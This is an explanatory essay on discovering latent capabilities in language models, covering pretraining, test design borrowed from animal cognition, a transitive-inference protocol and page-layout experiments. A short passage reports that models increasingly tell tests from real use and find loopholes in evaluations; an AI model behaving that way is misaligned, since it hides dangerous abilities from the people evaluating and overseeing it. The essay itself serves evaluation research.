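# Discovering AI capabilities that developers never trained or tested for

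## What it means for a capability to be latent

A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large amount of text. Li, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Understand Layout*, gave several language models plain-text pages with shopping lists in different corners, positioned only by spaces and line breaks, and asked what was on the list in the bottom-right corner. The models could often answer, even though they receive a page as one long string of symbols and their developers had built them to handle language, not page layout.

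A latent capability is something a model can do but does not show in ordinary use or existing tests. Someone with normal access could bring it out with reasonable effort, for example by rewording the prompt (the text a user gives the model), adding a tool or training the model a little more. Latent capabilities matter because developers, customers and governments decide what to do with a model partly based on what they think it can do. They learn this mostly from tests, which can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

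### Three separate claims

People who call an ability latent may mean that the developer did not train for it on purpose, that nobody tested for it, or that the model does not show it by default. Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Although the ability was unplanned, it was not hidden, because Anthropic tested for it and a one-paragraph prompt was enough to bring it out. The British government's AI Security Institute also observed it after directing the model to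 attack vulnerable test networks.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a Swiss model family that they deliberately trained on text in 1,811 languages but did not test in most of them. Their later training, which adapts a model to conversation, covered 149 languages, and they describe benchmarks in a further 94, leaving well over a thousand without a score. Speakers of those languages can still use whatever skill the models have in them by typing a sentence.

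The next version of the same family has an ability that its developers trained and measured, but that a user can easily miss. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) added a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The mode raises scores in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points on the smaller of the two models. Each request turns the mode on or off, and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the same either way. Someone who tested the model only with the mode off would underrate its mathematics by that margin.

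Whether a capability is latent depends on whether it has appeared in tests or ordinary use, not on what the developer intended. Intention still matters in practice, because people mostly write tests for abilities they expect.

A latent ability also has to be distinguished from an absent one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can draw it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. The same paper counts a capability as present when

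E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ

Here m is the model's score on a question q under a prompt p, E is the average over a range of questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed. The result must also hold under small rewordings of the prompts. The average depends on which prompts it includes. If one phrasing in a thousand works, the average over everyday phrasings will be near the baseline, while the average over the working phrasing and its close variants may be high. A capability is latent when the two averages differ in this way.

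Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is hard to classify in this scheme because a handful of examples may uncover a skill the model already had, while many thousands may create it. There is no agreed number of examples that separates these cases.

### How text prediction produces unplanned skills

Before training begins, developers divide text into tokens, the chunks a model handles as single units. An algorithm usually builds the list of possible tokens by merging characters that often occur together, so a common word gets its own token and a rare word is split into pieces. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the first Apertus models had 131,072. This division has effects that are hard to guess from outside. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, point out that frequent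 numbers such as 99 and 100 are single tokens, which causes trouble when a model must compute 100100100 + 999999, because it receives a few irregular blocks instead of the columns of digits a person sees. Models that looked poor at arithmetic with large numbers did much better once researchers reduced this problem.

Then comes pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and shifts the weights slightly, so that the right token would have been more probable. This happens over and over, across 15 trillion tokens in the case of the first Apertus models. Mathematically, the model learns to estimate the probability of a text x, made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

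p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. No particular skill appears anywhere in the formula.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes what developers do next. They fine-tune the model on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training strengthens the kinds that earn a reward. The reward comes from people's judgments or from automatic checks that a calculation is right or a program works. Finally, they build the model into a system with a chat window, filters and often a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated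 steps. Since January 2025, a growing share of the improvement in capabilities has come from these later stages and from extra computation when the model is used. An ability can therefore first appear, or first become easy to see, long after pretraining ends.

Predicting text can teach a model other tasks because text contains examples of them, as *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, argued. One web page in GPT-2's training data quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model that can translate "perfume" will give that last word a higher probability than a model that cannot, so training rewards translation there. Training also rewards recalling a date or summarizing an article wherever someone has written down such a task along with its result.

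The paper also makes the argument in general terms. Conventional training for translation shows a model an English sentence followed by its French version and scores it on the French part. Text prediction scores the model on the whole sequence, so a model that predicted the whole as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. Real training may not reach that point, and in small preliminary experiments Radford and colleagues found that models learned much more slowly this way than under direct supervision.

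GPT-2 could do several tasks that nobody had trained it for, but it did them poorly. It scored 55 on a reading comprehension test where people score about 89, without using the test's 127,000 training examples. When the researchers typed "TL;DR:" after a news article, it produced something that looked like a summary, though by the usual measure it was barely better than three sentences picked from the article at random. Translating from French into English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The best system of the time that had learned without translated pairs scored 33.5. Later models far surpassed GPT-2's results.

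### Why the skill is seldom absent from the training data

The translation score surprised the GPT-2 team because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the data. When they searched the remaining 40 gigabytes, they found about 10 megabytes of French. They had not intended to train the model to translate, but its data still included some French to learn from.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, studied the same question for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights and no intentional translation examples in its training. They used software to find passages in the training text that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, then matched sentences with the same meaning. Only 0.34% of the passages contained a translated pair, but in a collection of 780 billion tokens this came to more than 30 million pairs, with at least thousands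 for each of the 44 languages.

The pairs' presence in the data does not show that they caused the ability, so the team also trained smaller models with and without them. For widely used languages, removing the pairs lowered a one-billion-weight model's score by 7.4 BLEU points when it translated into English without examples. At eight billion weights, the loss was around 2 to 3 points in several conditions. The pairs helped less as models grew, which suggests that larger models learn more of the skill from text that is not translation. Nobody repeated the removal on the full-sized PaLM, so how far the trend continues is unknown.

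A later study, *Just Go Parallel* (2025), compared individual words and found that models more often translated a word correctly if the training data contained bilingual signals for it. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment, because common words probably have more such signals and are easier for other reasons too. When the researchers put all the translated text at the start of training, models learned to translate, then lost the ability once that text ran out, so seeing translated text at some point in training is not enough for a model to keep the ability.

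Other surprising skills probably have similar origins. Li and colleagues trace the ability to read page layout mainly to computer code, where runs of spaces carry meaning. Mythos Preview's security skills grew out of general progress in coding, so the word "explicitly" is important in Anthropic's statement. Outsiders cannot check this for most models, because even developers who publish a model's weights seldom publish its training data. A claim that a skill was wholly absent from the training text deserves suspicion unless someone has searched the text.

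### Performance and competence

PaLM's translations also show how a score can mislead. The standard prompt named the target language in English, for instance "French:". Briakou and colleagues used the language's own name instead, "Français:", and the quality of translation out of English rose by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the correct language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%, rather than from better translation. When the prompt included five worked examples, the choice of name made no difference.

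Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids claiming anything about what a model "knows". It illustrates the gap with a student who cheats and passes without having learned the material, and another who has learned it but fails out of anxiety. Anxiety here is an auxiliary factor, a demand of the test that affects the score but isn't part of the ability being tested. For PaLM, working out which language to write in was such a factor.

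A language model can also score well from memory if its training data contains test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. About 15% of the news documents in GPT-2's reading test were already in its training text, and it scored about 3 points higher on those. Such memory is not competence because it does not extend to new cases. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an imaginary model that cannot add but answers every sum in a giant stored table by looking it up.

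A false positive is a test result that credits a model with an ability it lacks, as the public did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues. A false negative denies a model an ability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that success on one test does not establish a capacity, and failure does not prove that it is missing. Millière and Rathkopf argue that, in practice, people who study language models apply this rule almost only to successes. They ask whether a good score came from a shortcut but take a bad score at face value.

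Elicitation, the main remedy for false negatives, means changing the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or, lightly, the weights, so that a model shows what it can do. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a reason to count abilities revealed this way as the model's own. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and the model is only the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. Everything around it, such as the software that divides text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, hidden instructions and content filters, is part of the test conditions. A better prompt changes those conditions but not the model. Abilities that appear after fine-tuning are harder to credit to the original model, since fine-tuning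 changes the weights and so, strictly, produces a different model.

### What each error costs

A false negative about a dangerous ability may lead a developer to release a model without protection against a misuse it can support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Some of these mistakes can't be undone, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are available for download. A false negative about a harmless ability is far less serious. For example, a company might buy special software for reading forms when the model it already pays for could do the job.

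False positives about dangerous abilities lead to unnecessary precautions. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers because of its security skills. Those skills were real, but if the tests had been wrong, everyone else would have gone without the model for no reason. False positives about useful abilities lead people to trust a model when they shouldn't. The report describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests before release and less well in real settings. A clinic that relied on a model's examination scores could therefore harm patients.

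Developers often have to act before they know whether they are more likely to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability p, and a precaution that costs C would prevent a loss L if it does. The precaution is worth taking when pL > C. For weapons, L is so large that even a small p justifies a considerable expense, which makes the developers' choice look sensible even on weak evidence. A poor test score should lower p, but only to the extent that the test would probably have detected the ability if the model had it.

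## Experiments adapted from the study of animal minds

Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, can't ask a pigeon what it understands, so they have to infer it from how the pigeon behaves in tests. In more than a century of this work, they have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities. In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue that people who test language models should borrow the methods psychologists developed in response to those mistakes.

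### Giving animals too much credit

By 1904 many German scientists believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do sums, read clocks and recognize playing cards, tapping out each answer with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed it too. Sceptics suspected von Osten of signalling the answers, but Hans could still answer when von Osten was away, and an official inquiry declared the abilities genuine.

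The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the text of a 2025 lecture. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He was reading small changes in the questioner's expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried. Sending von Osten away had ruled out tricks by him, but the other questioners gave the same involuntary signals. A control condition, which removes or changes one feature of a test to rule out an alternative explanation, rules out only the explanation its designer thought of.

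A high score can also come from a strategy that works only on the training material. In a study D. N. Farrer reported in 1967, chimpanzees saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it from several choices to earn food. They soon scored above 90%. A person would follow the single rule of choosing the matching picture. Further conditions showed that the chimpanzees had instead learned 17 separate rules, each for one particular arrangement, as Rane and colleagues explain in a draft submitted for peer review.

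The number of examples can determine which strategy an animal uses. In a 2008 experiment, pigeons memorized individual answers when a matching task used 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when the task used up to 768 pictures and was otherwise unchanged.

Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace found several such loopholes when they tested whether macaques can judge how many shapes a picture contains. A picture with more shapes usually has more ink, so a monkey could succeed by comparing ink. When the researchers kept the total inked area constant, pictures with more shapes had smaller shapes, and a monkey could succeed by comparing sizes. So they also varied the sizes almost at random. In all, they used seven sets of pictures, each meant to block some way of succeeding without a sense of number.

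Often another research group has to find the alternative explanation for a result. In a 2007 experiment that Mitchell describes, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, infants chose each puppet about equally often. The original team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognize. A 2024 replication of the original experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are far too rare in AI research, where teams usually report a score and move on.

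### Giving animals too little credit

Several kinds of test now suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects continue to exist, but early researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of an object they can't see. The researchers hid a treat in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the treat in the new place and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat. Later work, which Voudouris and colleagues summarize, found that the container had distracted the dogs, which were tracking it rather than the food.

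Tokens cause a similar problem in arithmetic with large numbers. Voudouris and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to make models divide numbers into tokens from the right. Cutting 1234567 into groups of three from the left gives 123, 456 and 7. Cutting it from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, the way people place commas, so each group lines up with the matching group in another number. This remedy works even though it doesn't make the sums any easier, which is good evidence that the earlier failures came partly from the format.

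Finding an obstacle does not by itself show that the ability is there. An animal may ignore a mark on its face in a mirror because it doesn't recognize itself or because it doesn't care about the mark. Since either could be true, we can't tell from the failure whether it recognizes itself. The case for dogs is stronger because researchers found the ability after removing the distraction, and found it again with other methods.

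### Five principles for testing models

Rane and colleagues reduce this experience to five pieces of advice:

1. Design control conditions with an adversarial attitude, by looking for other ways in which the subject could have succeeded.
2. Vary the materials and check that the ability survives.
3. Study how the subject fails, as well as how often.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
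5. Meet the subject "where it is", while noting its limitations.

The pictures for the macaques illustrate the advice on controls and materials. As for failures, Rane and colleagues would ask in which situations a model reasons logically and what those situations have in common, rather than whether it can reason logically.

Animal researchers use the word "functional" to describe what a behaviour does without making claims about the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less as the pups grow. This is functional teaching because it helps the pups learn, whether or not the adults understand what a pup knows. Rane and colleagues suggest the same label for models that pass tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Researchers still dispute whether models have this ability.

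The fifth piece of advice is meant to prevent false negatives. Rane and colleagues write that experimenters should scrutinize their own explanations without putting the subject at a disadvantage. A fish's inability to ride a bicycle, for example, doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. The researchers also recommend testing the same subject under two conditions where possible. If a dog drools more at a tone paired with food than at another tone, it has learned something about the tones, whereas a difference between two dogs might only mean that one of them drools more in general.

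### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues tried out their advice on transitive inference, the step from "A exceeds B" and "B exceeds C" to "A exceeds C". Researchers have reported it in animals including rats, pigeons, monkeys and wasps. In the standard animal experiment, the items have a hidden order, say A to G. The animal sees only neighbouring pairs, such as A with B or B with C, and gets a reward for choosing the higher-ranked item. Then the experimenter presents a new pair, such as B and D.

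An animal could pass without any step-by-step deduction. Suppose that it gives each item a number r and picks the item with the higher number. Training on neighbours pushes the numbers apart until r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and so on. Then r(A) > r(C) follows automatically, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps:

r(A) − r(C) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)]

If the numbers are a little noisy, they are easier to tell apart when the gap between them is larger, so such an animal would do better on distant pairs than on close ones. People, pigeons and macaques show this pattern, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. By contrast, an animal that memorized a separate answer for each training pair, as Farrer's chimpanzees did with their pictures, would do perfectly in training but have no basis for choosing between B and D.

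Rane and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one experiment, they gave the order of seven items in the prompt as six comparisons between neighbouring items, then asked about every possible pair. They used either the words "bigger than" or the symbol ">", and the items were animal names in order of size, animal names in reverse order of size, or random eight-character strings.

The other experiment was closer to the animal version. The researchers chose seven words with no natural order and arranged them in a hidden one. After an introductory prompt, GPT-4o saw two neighbouring words at a time, chose one, and learned whether the choice was correct. Each of the six pairs appeared ten times, for 60 training trials, and the whole procedure ran ten times with new pairings. The model learned the pairs within three to five trials each. Then it had to choose between words that had never appeared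 together. The draft gives these accuracies:

| What GPT-4o received | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Animal names in true order of size | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Random strings in a stated order | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Animal names in reverse order of size | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Words in a hidden order, learned from feedback | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. The model was always right on very short problems with a stated order, such as A against C. Rane and colleagues concluded that their results demonstrate "the lack of a generalizable TI [transitive inference] ability in GPT-4o".

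### A missing ability or an ambiguous task

The score of 0.92 on random strings is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. GPT-4o had no prior knowledge of how those strings compared, so it had to get the answers from the comparisons in the prompt. But it did not treat feedback about words as evidence of an order.

The feedback did not require the model to learn a ranking, because the six training pairs are equally compatible with a ranking and with a set of unrelated facts about which word goes with which. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors does not beat rock. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about training on neighbouring pairs in general in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. They say that a model's answers to the distant pairs show its learning biases and do "not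 represent a capability per se".

Their own experiments show that the same kind of network can succeed or fail at comparing distant items, depending on its training. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to compare pairs of images from an ordered set of seven. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the networks stored it in their weights and could compare distant images after training only on neighbours. When the order changed with every example, the networks had to read it from their input. Those trained only on neighbours looked up the matching pair and copied the answer, which failed on distant pairs except for some that included the first or last image. Networks also trained on distant pairs learned to infer the order from their input, so the design of the network did not prevent this.

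This also shows how GPT-4o's task differed from the animals'. A pigeon's brain changes during training, while GPT-4o's weights stayed the same and the record of 60 trials was in its prompt. Its situation was more like that of the networks that copied. Fine-tuning the model on the neighbouring pairs would be closer to the pigeon's training. However, Geerts and colleagues' networks were tiny, and GPT-4o's training resembled neither of their set-ups, so they offer a plausible explanation of its failure but don't prove it.

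They also tested seven large language models on problems with a stated order, adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to imagine the items on a number line or a circle. A circle doesn't help with ranking, because an item on it can come both before and after another. In every model but the smallest, the number line led to better answers than the circle. The benefit was greatest when the stated order was unfamiliar or contradicted common knowledge. A hint about a problem's structure can therefore change a model's score without teaching it any of the answers.

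Rane and colleagues' interpretation has some support. Animals face the same ambiguity and still choose as if there were an order, and one might expect a general ability to appear without a hint. A company that wants to know what GPT-4o will do by default can also take the result at face value. But the result is weak evidence that the model cannot infer an order from feedback, because the study lacks the obvious control, which would repeat the same trials with one added sentence stating that the words have a fixed ranking.

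The draft's description of its test pairs adds to the doubt. Rane and colleagues write that they left out words near the ends of the order, but they report test pairs two to six steps apart, and the only two of the seven words that are six steps apart are A and G. If that pair was tested, GPT-4o could have got it right just by remembering that A had always been correct and G never had. But the model did no better on the most distant pairs than on the others. So if A and G were tested together, the trouble was probably broader than a failure to infer an order, and might lie in how the model understood the test.

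### Results on newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it is now several generations old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the feedback experiment on a newer large model, though newer models have taken many tests in which the prompt states the comparisons.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shuffled statements describing a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked about the two people at the ends. For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, the model got 77.1% right without written reasoning and 99.9% at its high reasoning setting. For lines of 2,048 people, it still got 94% right at that setting, but only 65% when the researchers reworded the statements, for instance as "Bob is behind Amy".

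These figures do not show that GPT-5.4 can follow a chain of a thousand steps. The person at the front never appears behind anyone, so a single statement about that person settles the question. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut themselves. Their results are more useful for showing how wording affects a score, because they asked every question in two equivalent forms and counted three outcomes. Let R be the share of questions that a model gets right in both forms, D the share it gets wrong in both and U the share it gets right in only one. Then

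R + D + U = 1, and average accuracy = R + U/2

GPT-5-mini scored similarly on the two forms, 70% and 72%, but it answered only 54.6% of questions correctly in both (R). On 32.9% of questions, it was right in one form and wrong in the other. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when "in front of" and "behind" became "left" and "right". With the new words it answered "yes" 78% of the time, although half the correct answers were "no".

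In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the shortcut by asking only about items away from the ends. They tested 22 models with public weights. When the models compared things they knew from training, such as the populations of countries, most did better on distant pairs, as the animals did. When they had to answer directly from unfamiliar comparisons in the prompt, most did worse as the distance grew, as expected if each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Fifteen of 18 models showed both patterns. Models answered the unfamiliar problems better when they could write out their reasoning, and they generally needed more reasoning for more distant pairs.

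This conflicts with the earlier work on GPT-4o, in which Rane and colleagues found a positive correlation between distance and accuracy in all six versions of their stated-order test, even with random strings. They asked about every pair, so their most distant pairs always included an item from the end of the list, and the shortcut may explain at least part of the difference.

Russin and colleagues' results also help explain the score of 0.78 on reversed animal names. Without written reasoning, accuracy in most combinations of model and topic was higher when the stated order matched the real world than when it was reversed. Written reasoning raised accuracy on the reversed problems in 98 of 110 combinations. GPT-4o probably lost points on reversed animals because its knowledge of their real sizes interfered.

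### Morgan's Canon and its critics

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed animal research's best-known rule against over-attributing mental abilities. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if one "lower in the psychological scale" would explain it. The rule favours the explanation that Hans read faces over the explanation that he did arithmetic. Rane and colleagues recommend similar caution with language models.

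A pigeon's success on a transitive inference test that GPT-4o failed does not show that the pigeon is the better reasoner, because psychologists still disagree about whether animals that pass such tests reason their way to the answer or rely on learned associations. Allen (2006), a philosopher, notes that researchers worked out the associative explanations for a simple task with five items, and that it is unclear how well those explanations extend to a troop of monkeys with scores of ranked members. A laboratory at Drake University reports on its page *relational learning* that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired performance only in pigeons that were not relying on the reward value of each item, so two pigeons may pass the same test in different ways.

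With language models, it is unclear which explanation counts as lower. Looking up answers in a table of every possible sum involves no thought, but the table would be enormous. A procedure for addition is compact, so training may well favour it. Pigeons similarly stopped memorizing pictures once there were hundreds of them.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has criticized the way researchers apply the Canon. His 2013 paper paired the Canon with David Hume's principle that people should explain similar behaviour in humans and animals in the same way. Buckner calls the usual mistake "anthropofabulation". Millière and Rathkopf explain it as a combination of definitions of mental abilities modelled on humans and an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. Researchers then hold animals to a standard that people might not meet either. Buckner has since extended his criticism to the study of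 machines, where he warns against fighting one bias with another.

Millière and Rathkopf develop the point for language models and describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. One is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, which overlooks three kinds of auxiliary factors that can also cause failure.

The demands of a task can hide an ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models on pairs of sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each. Having to make an explicit judgment hid some of the models' sensitivity to grammar.

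A second kind is a limit on computation. One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step many times before it answers. When asked what was "too big" if someone had to get larger jars for some glow sticks, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The third kind is interference. For example, a network may have learned a general method for a type of arithmetic, but its memorized answers still override that method. The reversed animal names look like another example of interference.

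When species are tested under unequal conditions, the effect of those conditions can look like a difference between the species. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

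Anyone could use auxiliary factors to excuse any failure, so the idea needs limits. Millière and Rathkopf require that an auxiliary factor actually lowers performance and that it is conceptually separate from the ability in question. In the feedback experiment, whether the second condition is met depends on how transitive inference is defined. If it means drawing a conclusion from known comparisons, then noticing that feedback implies a ranking is an auxiliary factor, and GPT-4o's failure is little evidence against the ability. If it means learning an order from experience, then noticing the ranking is part of the ability, and the failure is evidence against it. Rane and colleagues do not choose between these definitions, though their conclusion depends on the choice.

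The other form of bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful strategy because humans don't use it. The test should be whether the strategy works on new cases. By this standard, Farrer's chimpanzees had not learned to match pictures in general, because their 17 rules for particular arrangements would not help them with a new one. A model that uses an unfamiliar but reliable method of addition can add. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of image-recognition systems that rely on surface textures and can fail after changes too small for a person to see. It is reasonable to doubt those systems because of these failures, but not merely because people don't recognize objects by texture.

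### Whether animal methods suit language models

Some researchers object that methods for testing creatures without language are a poor fit for language models. These models depend on text and use huge amounts of data and computing power, so they may have too little in common with any animal for the comparison to be worthwhile.

Rane and colleagues reply that animals are already extremely varied and the same experimental practices have worked across them. They also see an advantage in tests that use little language, since a fluent model can define transitive inference perfectly and still fail to apply it. They admit that the methods may reveal less than they hope.

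The reply works for the general habits, because controls and varied materials do not depend on what the subject is made of. It is less convincing for particular tasks. Taking most of the language out of a test may put a language model at the kind of disadvantage that the fifth principle warns against, and the feedback experiment could be an example. Researchers can also explain a task to a model in a sentence or restart it with no memory of the previous question, which no animal laboratory can do. Giving up those options to stay close to the animal version makes little sense. Unlike an animal, though, a model may have read about the experiment before taking part in it.

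Millière and Rathkopf answer the opposite objection, that human thought is the only proper standard for judging models because models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these abilities as a guide to what to look for, which researchers can revise as they learn how models work.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a tester suspects that a current model can infer a hidden ranking from feedback. The following plan would check this while guarding against both kinds of error.

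The tester first defines the ability, which here is choosing the higher-ranked of two words that have never appeared together, after right-or-wrong feedback only on pairs of words next to each other in the ranking. The plan measures this ability and, separately, whether the model uses it unprompted.

A program then invents nine meaningless words and puts them in a random order, A to I. The 80 training trials show each of the eight neighbouring pairs ten times, in shuffled order. The test uses only the seven inner words, B to H. Each of these was right in half of its training trials and wrong in the other half, so counting successes doesn't reveal their order. The inner words form 15 pairs that are not neighbours, between two and six steps apart. Because a program writes and scores every question, the tester's expectations can't influence the wording, as they influenced the facial expressions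 of the people questioning Hans.

Each test question starts from a fresh copy of the training record, so no answer can influence another. The tester asks every question twice, swapping the positions of the two words, and computes R, D and U as Jiang and Zhai did. A model that has no information about the order will have R and D about equal, whatever its biases. If it always picks the word on the left, both are zero. If it has fixed but arbitrary preferences among the words, both are around 50%. An R well above D is evidence of the ability.

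The tester repeats all this with 40 sets of words and uses the same sets in every one of these conditions:

- feedback alone
- feedback, plus a sentence saying that the words have a fixed ranking
- feedback, plus room to write out reasoning before answering
- feedback with both additions
- no feedback, but a list of the eight comparisons in plain words
- feedback based on a different random order of the same words, with answers scored against the original order

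The last condition, like Pfungst's uninformed questioner, removes the information needed for the answer, so R should fall to the level of D. Before looking at the other results, the tester also checks that the model answers at least 90% of the neighbouring pairs correctly after training, because a model that never learned the pairs cannot infer anything from them.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
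| R is well above D even with feedback from a different order | The words or questions give away the answer, and the test needs repair |
| R is well above D with feedback alone | The model infers a ranking by default |
| R rises well above D only with the added sentence | The ability is latent, and the ambiguity of the task was hiding it |
| R rises well above D only with written reasoning | The ability is latent, and direct answers leave too little computation |
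| R is well above D only with the listed comparisons | The model can combine stated comparisons, but nothing shows that it can extract them from feedback |

The number of sets, 40, matters more than the number of questions in each, because all the questions in a set share one training record and a problem with that record can affect them all. The tester should therefore average R − D within each set and compare the 40 averages. The tester should also plot accuracy against distance. If accuracy rises with distance, the model may be comparing positions on an internal scale, and if it falls, the model is more likely to be working through the order step by step.

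If the model fails in every condition with feedback, the tester can fine-tune it on only the neighbouring pairs and then test it on the other pairs. Success would show that a little training is enough to produce the ability, but not whether the original model already had it. The same plan would work for many other suspected abilities, including reading the layout of a page, though the tester would need different materials and would have different shortcuts to block.

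## Controlled tests of whether language models can read text layout

Page layout suits controlled testing because an experimenter can remove it without changing any words. Li and colleagues did this in 2024, after noticing the skill while exploring how well OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions. The model could pick out the text in the centre of a page. After seeing the digits 0, 1 and 2 drawn as five-by-five grids of ones and zeros, it produced a recognizable 3. But it might have been trained on similar drawings, and a few successes don't show how often it fails.

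### Shopping lists on a canvas of spaces

The shopping-list test, called TextLayoutQA, has 300 generated pages. The lists on a page are labeled A, B, C and D, and each list's items line up under its label. Each page has three questions, for a total of 900. They ask for the contents of one named list, two named lists together, or the list in a particular corner.

The control condition replaces every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space. On one page, list A contains footwear, movies, walkers and jet skis, while list B beside it contains only lenses. Without the layout, the top half of this page reads "A B footwear lenses movies walkers jet skis", and nothing shows that movies belong to A.

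The researchers scored answers with the F-score, which penalizes both wrong items and missing ones. Let P be the share of items in the model's answer that are correct, and R the share of the correct items that the answer includes. Then

F = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "lenses" and the model replies "lenses, movies", P is 1/2, R is 1 and F is about 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100.

| Model | Layout kept | Layout removed | Gain from layout |
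|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.83 | 65.42 | 33.41 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87.77 | 61.80 | 25.97 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 68.69 | 47.00 | 21.69 |
| Llama2-13B | 61.93 | 53.45 | 8.48 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 60.82 | 47.08 | 13.74 |
| Llama2-7B | 58.80 | 47.47 | 11.33 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 49.52 | 33.52 | 16.00 |

Without layout, a model can mostly only guess at the answers, but its scores can still look high because the F-score gives partial credit. On the page with the jet skis, a model that answered every question by listing all eight items would average 46. Several models scored about that without layout, so they may have done little more than list the items.

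Such a strategy could not score anywhere near GPT-4-Turbo's 98.83. Llama2-13B also used the layout, since its score rose when the layout was present, but it still made many mistakes. So in 2024 the skill was close to perfect in one model and weak in others.

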